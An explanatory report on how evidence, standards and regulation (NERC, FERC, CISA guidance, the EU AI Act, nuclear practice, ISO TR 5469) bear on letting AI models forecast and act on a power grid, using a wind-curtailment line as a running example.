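No company can collect enough evidence to cover a system's whole lifetime before putting it into service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might cover only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million. It argues that an aircraft type initially needs only enough evidence to cover a small fleet for the first six months. If those months go well, they provide evidence for the next six, with more aircraft.

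Bishop and colleagues apply the same idea to driverless cars. They calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much further the cars can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an acceptable level. Their method relies on cautious assumptions about the evidence gathered before the cars' first trips.

The simpler formula for clean running gives a 90% chance, after 900 clean curtailments, that the next 100 will also be clean. If the company accepts that level of confidence, it should review the record after 100 more curtailments. If it extends the software from one wind farm to ten, it may reach that review ten times as fast. Bishop and colleagues likewise find that the horizon in months grows more slowly for a growing fleet than for one of constant size.

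A 90% chance would be reasonable for cuts of 10 MW, where a failure wastes some wind power, but much too low for an action that could black out the town. The formula is also valid only if the next 100 actions resemble the first 900, so the system needs a separate record from storms before it may act in them.

Some functions are needed too rarely for a trial to justify giving the system authority over them. The grid needs our emergency cut only once in 50 years, so even a long trial would probably end without a real demand for it. The case for that function has to rest on tests, simulations and a simple design.

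### What an update does to the record

Suppose engineers retrain the software on last winter's data after it has made 900 clean curtailments. Read strictly, IEC 61508 would not count those curtailments as evidence for the retrained version, because an earlier version made them. The standard accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021).

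They consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to decide how much less. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad fix can do, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards.

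Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that assessors who start from their beliefs about the old version can draw overly optimistic conclusions from tests of the new one, even when the new version is certainly an improvement.

For example, suppose we thought the old version was equally likely to be good, failing on 1 in 10,000 demands, or terrible, failing on 1 in 10. A hundred clean tests would practically rule out "terrible". Now suppose an improvement removes the kind of fault that tests find easily. The new version is certainly no worse, but its bad case might be a failure on 1 in 1,000 demands. A hundred clean tests would leave us only 52% confident that the new version is good, because a version that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands would usually pass them too.

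*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much evidence an old record provides after a change. Its example is a driverless car that moves from winter to summer conditions with the same software. The paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under that assumption, 1,000 clean winter runs replaced only about 120 clean summer runs. Adding the winter runs to 200 summer runs raised confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs from 84% to 90%. Further winter runs would eventually add almost nothing, because they wouldn't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

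That suggests a company should count some, but not all, of a system's earlier record after retraining it. It doesn't establish how much, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues left software updates to future work. Until better estimates exist, a company could decide which checks to repeat based on which parts of the system have changed.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | What to repeat |
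|---|---|---|
| New wording on the dispatcher's screen | The record of the forecasts and equipment | A test of whether dispatchers understand it |
| A new trigger in a readable rule | Tests of the meters, relays and communications | All simulated emergencies, plus the study of false actions |
| The same model, retrained | The record of the fixed limits and the fallback | Replay, then silent running beside the old version |
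| A new kind of model or new inputs | The same, if those parts are separate from the model | All five steps |
| A new power line, with the same software | Tests of unchanged equipment | Simulations of the new grid, then silent running |

After retraining, engineers can compare the old and new versions on the same archived cases. If both versions give the same order in 5,900 of 6,000 cases, engineers can examine the other 100 by hand. This finds new mistakes quickly, but it doesn't find mistakes that both versions make, and it covers only conditions in the archive. The cases should include the failure that prompted the update, but handling it correctly is weak evidence because the engineers changed the model with that failure in mind.

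Monthly retraining would produce each new version before the previous one had finished three months of silent running or the review of a remedial action scheme. The old version can stay in use while a new one runs silently, provided that the old version's error rates are still acceptable. After the switch, the company should keep the old version ready for a few months in case it has to switch back.

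## Who sets the rules, and what do they require?

The company that runs our line sets some of its own targets, limits and tests, and regulators set others. In North America and Europe, for example, the law sets how often grid companies must study the effects of losing a component. Most of what governments and industry groups have published about AI in control rooms is only advice.

### How a grid standard becomes binding

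North America's standards for the high-voltage grid come from NERC, a non-profit organisation that the US energy regulator FERC supervises. Congress created the arrangement in 2005, and FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) filled in the details. A standard goes through six stages:

1. **Proposal.** Someone sends NERC a request that describes a risk and the standard that would address it. FERC can also order NERC to produce one.
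2. **Drafting.** A team made up mostly of industry experts writes the text and publishes it for comment.
3. **Ballot.** Registered voters vote in ten groups, which include transmission owners, generators and small electricity users.
4. **Adoption.** NERC's board adopts the standard and files it with FERC.
5. **Federal approval.** Under the U.S. Code (2014), the standard takes effect when FERC approves it. FERC can send a standard back but can't rewrite it.
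6. **Audit and penalties.** Regional organisations check that companies comply. A violation can cost more than $1 million a day. As FERC (2010) explains, a penalty that NERC files stands after 30 days unless someone applies for a review or FERC steps in.

Canadian provinces make their own decisions about NERC's standards. In Nova Scotia, for example, the power company must follow the standards once the provincial energy board has approved them.

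Under the rules that NERC is now revising, each group in the ballot has one vote, which it splits in proportion to its members' votes, and a standard needs two-thirds of the total to pass. A group with fewer than ten voters gets only a tenth of a vote for each of them. Suppose only two groups take part, and 45 of 60 transmission owners vote in favour while all four small users vote against. The owners contribute 0.75 of their one vote in favour, and the users contribute none of their 0.4. The standard gets 0.75 / 1.4, or 54%, so it fails even though 70% of the voters supported it.

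The companies that have to follow a standard help to write it and can block it. Their involvement makes an unworkable standard less likely, but it takes time and depends on enough people taking part. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) reports that the number of registered voters fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and that four of the ten voting groups have never had enough voters to reach their full weight.

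In 2024 NERC's usual standards process failed to produce two standards that FERC had ordered, one on generators in cold weather and one on keeping solar, wind and battery plants connected during disturbances. NERC's board completed both under a special power it had held for more than a decade but never used.

NERC is now trying to speed the process up. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, reports that the board accepted a task force's proposals in February 2026. The proposals include setting priorities twice a year, simplifying the ballot and adding a faster route for urgent projects. In June, NERC was still collecting comments on the necessary rule changes.

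### What NERC and FERC have done about AI

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024. It isn't a standard, so auditors can't penalise a company for ignoring it.

Since then, NERC and FERC have mostly dealt with AI as a source of electricity demand, because the data centres that run it use so much power. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), large computing loads have disconnected from the grid many times since 2022, in ways that planning studies had not predicted. In April 2026, NERC's board approved an alert listing essential actions for grid companies. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes the alert and a non-binding guideline as interim measures ahead of future standards.

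On 16 July, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to file at least one reliability standard on computing loads. Mali (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, lists three new standards and two existing ones in the project. The standards may well make the grid safer, but they deal with data centres that suddenly stop drawing power and don't address whether a model may open a breaker.

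NERC has also reviewed its security standards, and AI was one of the risks it set out to examine. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports a survey with 88 responses in which attacks on AI tools ranked 18th out of 21 risks and regulatory lag ranked 20th. The scores were close together, and 43 respondents complained about the number of risks, so the exact ranks don't mean much. None of the review's recommended changes to standards is specifically about AI. The most relevant one gives higher priority to a project on cloud services, where many AI models run. That project dates from 2023 and was still collecting informal comments in August 2026.

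Existing standards still apply to a company that uses AI. It has to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, whatever software it uses. If a learned model became part of a remedial action scheme, the scheme would need the same review as any other under PRC-012-2. But these standards mainly cover the condition of the grid and the design of particular schemes, and they don't limit how often the forecast for our line may be wrong.

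### Advice from nine security agencies

The most detailed government advice on AI in operational technology is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with eight other agencies on 3 December 2025. The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

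The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They are stricter about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their other recommendations include the following:

- Before choosing AI, check whether an established technology would do the job.
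- Test first on equipment built for testing, then on a realistic copy of the system, and only then on the live one.
- Set thresholds for going back to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's performance drops.
- Train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, or their own senses.
- Send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to the control network.
- Record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from a person's.
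- Ask suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and to let the operator switch it off.

The guidance leaves most of the numbers to the company. Its worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example includes targets for the benefits, such as 25% less downtime, and a limit on network traffic. But its only requirements for accuracy are that detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare". For our line, the company would have to decide how many missed overloads should return control to the simple 81 MW trigger. The agencies do tell operators to compare false alarms with how often real events happen, which is good advice because most alarms for rare events are false.

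The agencies acknowledge that existing AI standards are mainly for office and business computing, not for operational technology. They list three documents from the European standards body ETSI as a starting point. All three are about cybersecurity, so a model could satisfy them and still forecast overloads badly.

The guidance is entirely voluntary. Its reliance on a person in the loop calls for some caution, because the radiologists in an earlier experiment often followed wrong suggestions.

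### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, a binding law, classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list doesn't include flood defences or railways, although separate EU safety law covers railway equipment.

The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An AI system that made our emergency cut would probably qualify. A model that only looks for the cheapest wind farm to turn down probably wouldn't. The forecast the dispatcher uses is somewhere in between, and its provider makes the first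 judgement about whether it qualifies.

The provider of a high-risk system has three main duties that affect the checks before an action.

**Risk management.** The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life. Before selling the system, it must define measures and thresholds, then test the system against them.

The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the instructions must state how accurate it is. It must also cope with faults, which may require a backup. If the system keeps learning while in use, the provider must reduce the risk that the system's outputs distort what it learns.

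**Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. Software could reduce a wind farm's output on its own if the dispatcher could step in. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk and on how independently the system acts. Being able to stop the software afterwards adds little protection when an action takes effect within a second. The Act's rule that two people must confirm a result applies to identifying people from biometric data, not to infrastructure.

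The EU AI Act does not require an outside check of AI safety components for the grid. Providers assess their own compliance, whereas the owner of a remedial action scheme in North America has to send the design to someone else to review. Authorities can still investigate, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

#### Which date applies?

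These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, including safety components in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, such as machinery. The first date applies to an AI system that protects our line.

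A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to leave old software alone, as would an approval that lapsed with every update. The Act partly solves this problem for systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment. A company that wants to retrain every month could describe the retraining and its limits in advance.

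The Act's requirements are general, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the matching requirement. But the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, didn't go out for public comment until that October. The delay was one of the main reasons for the postponement. Without the standards, a provider has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means for a grid forecast.

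### A bright line between two kinds of AI

Some suppliers of control systems have proposed a much simpler rule. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing from a working group at the International Society of Automation, an engineering association, but it isn't the association's official position. Participants came from NERC and from companies such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric. The briefing supports research by Tim Roxey, NERC's former chief security officer.

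The group wanted a "bright line" beyond which generative AI, such as a large language model, may not act alone. It treats other machine learning more leniently.

| How critical the controlled system is | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as systems whose failure could cause a cascading blackout | Guides the operator, who decides | May act alone |
| Medium | Suggests actions, and the operator chooses | May act alone |
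| Lowest | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The briefing's limit applies only to the top row, but it also requires a person to decide in the middle row. So in practice, generative AI may act alone only in the least critical systems.

The reason for the distinction is that generative AI can give different answers to the same question, while engineers can test other machine learning because it is "deterministic". This seems to conflate being repeatable with being fully testable. A trained neural network usually does give the same output for the same input, but nobody can test every combination of thousands of meter readings, so it can still be wrong in a storm unlike any it was trained or tested on. The briefing also describes machine learning that keeps adjusting as it runs, so last month's tests were of a slightly different system.

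In one of the briefing's fictional examples, an operator called Jim sets the maximum load for an electric-vehicle charging station. An AI assistant recommends the limit, based on a machine-learning forecast made the day before. The forecast is wrong, the station draws too much power, and a local line disconnects. The bright line wouldn't have prevented this failure, because a human did make the decision. To prevent it, the briefing suggests comparing the settings with live readings from the grid.

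The bright-line rule is still useful as a minimum because it is easy to understand and an inspector can check compliance without knowing how a model works. But if a system is allowed to act on its own using a learned forecast, that forecast needs as much evidence as any other safety function.

### Nuclear power and functional safety

The suppliers' concern with testing comes partly from nuclear power. In the 1990s, American reactors relied on circuit boards for some safety controls, and engineers could test the boards' logic thoroughly. By the early 2010s, small computers had replaced the boards. Their software had well over 20,000 lines of code, and some engineers consider 20,000 the upper limit for formal proof. Many companies therefore discussed performance tests as a substitute in their applications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had to approve the upgrades.

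For some systems whose failure would have extremely serious consequences, engineers added another layer, putting a simple logic device that they could test fully around the complex one. The simple device limits what the complex one may do. Researchers now build similar safety shields for learned grid controllers.

Nuclear regulators have begun to apply similar thinking to AI. The NRC's strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 distinguishes four levels of AI use, from informing people to acting without them. In September 2024 the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications. These are not new legal requirements, so a plant that wanted AI in a safety system would still have to persuade its regulator under the existing rules.

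The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a finer classification than the suppliers' two kinds of AI. Their technical report TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II is AI that doesn't fully fit those standards, but for which engineers can identify the properties it needs and ways to achieve them.
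- Class III is AI for which no such methods are known.

The report also considers what the AI does. A model that makes a safety decision needs far more scrutiny than one that engineers have separated from the safety function. On our line, a neural network that triggers the emergency cut would probably be in class II at best. If the simple 81 MW trigger starts the cut and the network only suggests cheaper actions earlier, the network's errors matter much less, provided the network can't interfere with the trigger.

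TR 5469 contains only guidance. A follow-up, TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements. The existing standard, IEC 61508, offers little help because it predates modern machine learning. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

### Which checks are compulsory?

The table compares the main sources on three kinds of check. "Approval" covers permission to put a system into service or to take a single action.

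| Source | Status | Independent confirmation | Testing | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRC-012-2 | Binding for remedial action schemes | Required: the reliability coordinator reviews the design | Required: the whole scheme, every 6 or 12 years | Required before service, not for each action |
| European and North American rules on contingency studies | Binding | Not required for forecasts | Required: a study of the grid every 15 or 30 minutes | Not covered |
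| US nuclear licensing | Binding for safety systems | Required: the NRC reviews the evidence | Required | Required before a major upgrade |
| EU AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Not required: the provider assesses its own system | Required before sale | Not required for each action, but people must be able to step in |
| CISA and partners | Advice | Advised: compare with other sensors | Advised: away from the live system first | Advised for critical actions |
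| *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* | Proposal | Advised in one example: compare settings with live grid readings | Advised, including simulated attacks | Advised for generative AI, except in the least critical systems |

The only independent confirmation the binding rules require is a review of a design. None of them requires a company to get a second forecast that could disagree with the first. A company could comply with every binding rule in the table and still rely on one model, with one set of inputs, to predict that our line is about to overload.

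### Fixed rules or a safety case?

Under a fixed rule, such as the requirement that a grid company assess the grid every 30 minutes, the regulator decides what the company must do. Under a goal-based approach, the regulator sets an aim and the company has to show that it has achieved it, usually in a safety case. British nuclear regulation largely works this way.

The best argument for fixed rules is that an auditor can check whether a company followed them, for example by using a log to see whether a study ran on time. A company under financial pressure also can't argue that this month should be an exception. Fixed rules also suit small companies, which may not have the specialists to write a safety case or to recognise a bad one.

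Supporters of safety cases reply that a company can follow a rule and still be unsafe. The owner of Taum Sauk could report that both backup probes had passed their tests, but someone had since moved the probes too high to work. To make a good safety case, the owner would have had to explain why the probes would get wet before the wall overflowed. Goals also last longer than rules when technology changes. "Show that the cut fails fewer than 5 times in 10,000" applies to a neural network as well as a relay, whereas a rule about relays would need redrafting and another ballot.

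Safety cases can also go badly wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A company that has already paid for an AI system has a similar reason to conclude that it works.

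Fixed rules and safety cases can cover different parts of one system. Fixed rules seem better for anything an inspector can read, such as who may send an order, when an approval expires, and whether an N-1 study came first. The accuracy of a learned forecast needs a safety case, because nobody can yet write a rule that separates good models from bad ones. Someone outside the company should then try to find the weakest assumption in that case. PRC-012-2 already combines the two approaches by setting fixed test intervals and requiring a review of whether the design is safe.

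### Sector regulators or one law for AI?

A sector regulator knows what a mistake would do, so it can set specific requirements. NERC's standards, for example, can specify how the grid must perform if a scheme acts unnecessarily, because engineers have studied such failures for decades. A general law has to cover water-pressure monitors and exam-marking software with the same wording, so it ends up requiring "appropriate" accuracy. Sector regulators already have auditors who understand the equipment.

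The strongest argument for a general law is that sector regulation has large gaps. According to the suppliers' briefing, most of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in the United States have no regulator with enforceable rules of this kind. Where a regulator does have such rules, they usually bind the companies that own the equipment, not its suppliers. If 20 grid companies use a flawed model, NERC can penalise them but not the supplier. The EU AI Act, by contrast, places most of its duties on the provider, which is often the only company able to fix the model.

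*Unified by Design*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, argues for unified oversight of AI agents on the US grid. It warns that one stolen credential could cause disruptions that spread at machine speed. That risk is a good reason for common security requirements, since an attack can cross from one regulator's jurisdiction into another's. It provides weaker support for a common accuracy requirement, because an error rate that is acceptable for a river forecast may be far too high for a relay.

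General law could sensibly require suppliers to test their models, keep records and disclose known weaknesses, while sector regulators decide how often a given action may fail. Europe will have a similar arrangement from December 2027, when the AI Act will apply alongside the grid rule that requires a contingency study every 15 minutes. But someone still has to set a maximum failure rate for models that act on the grid, because neither law contains one.
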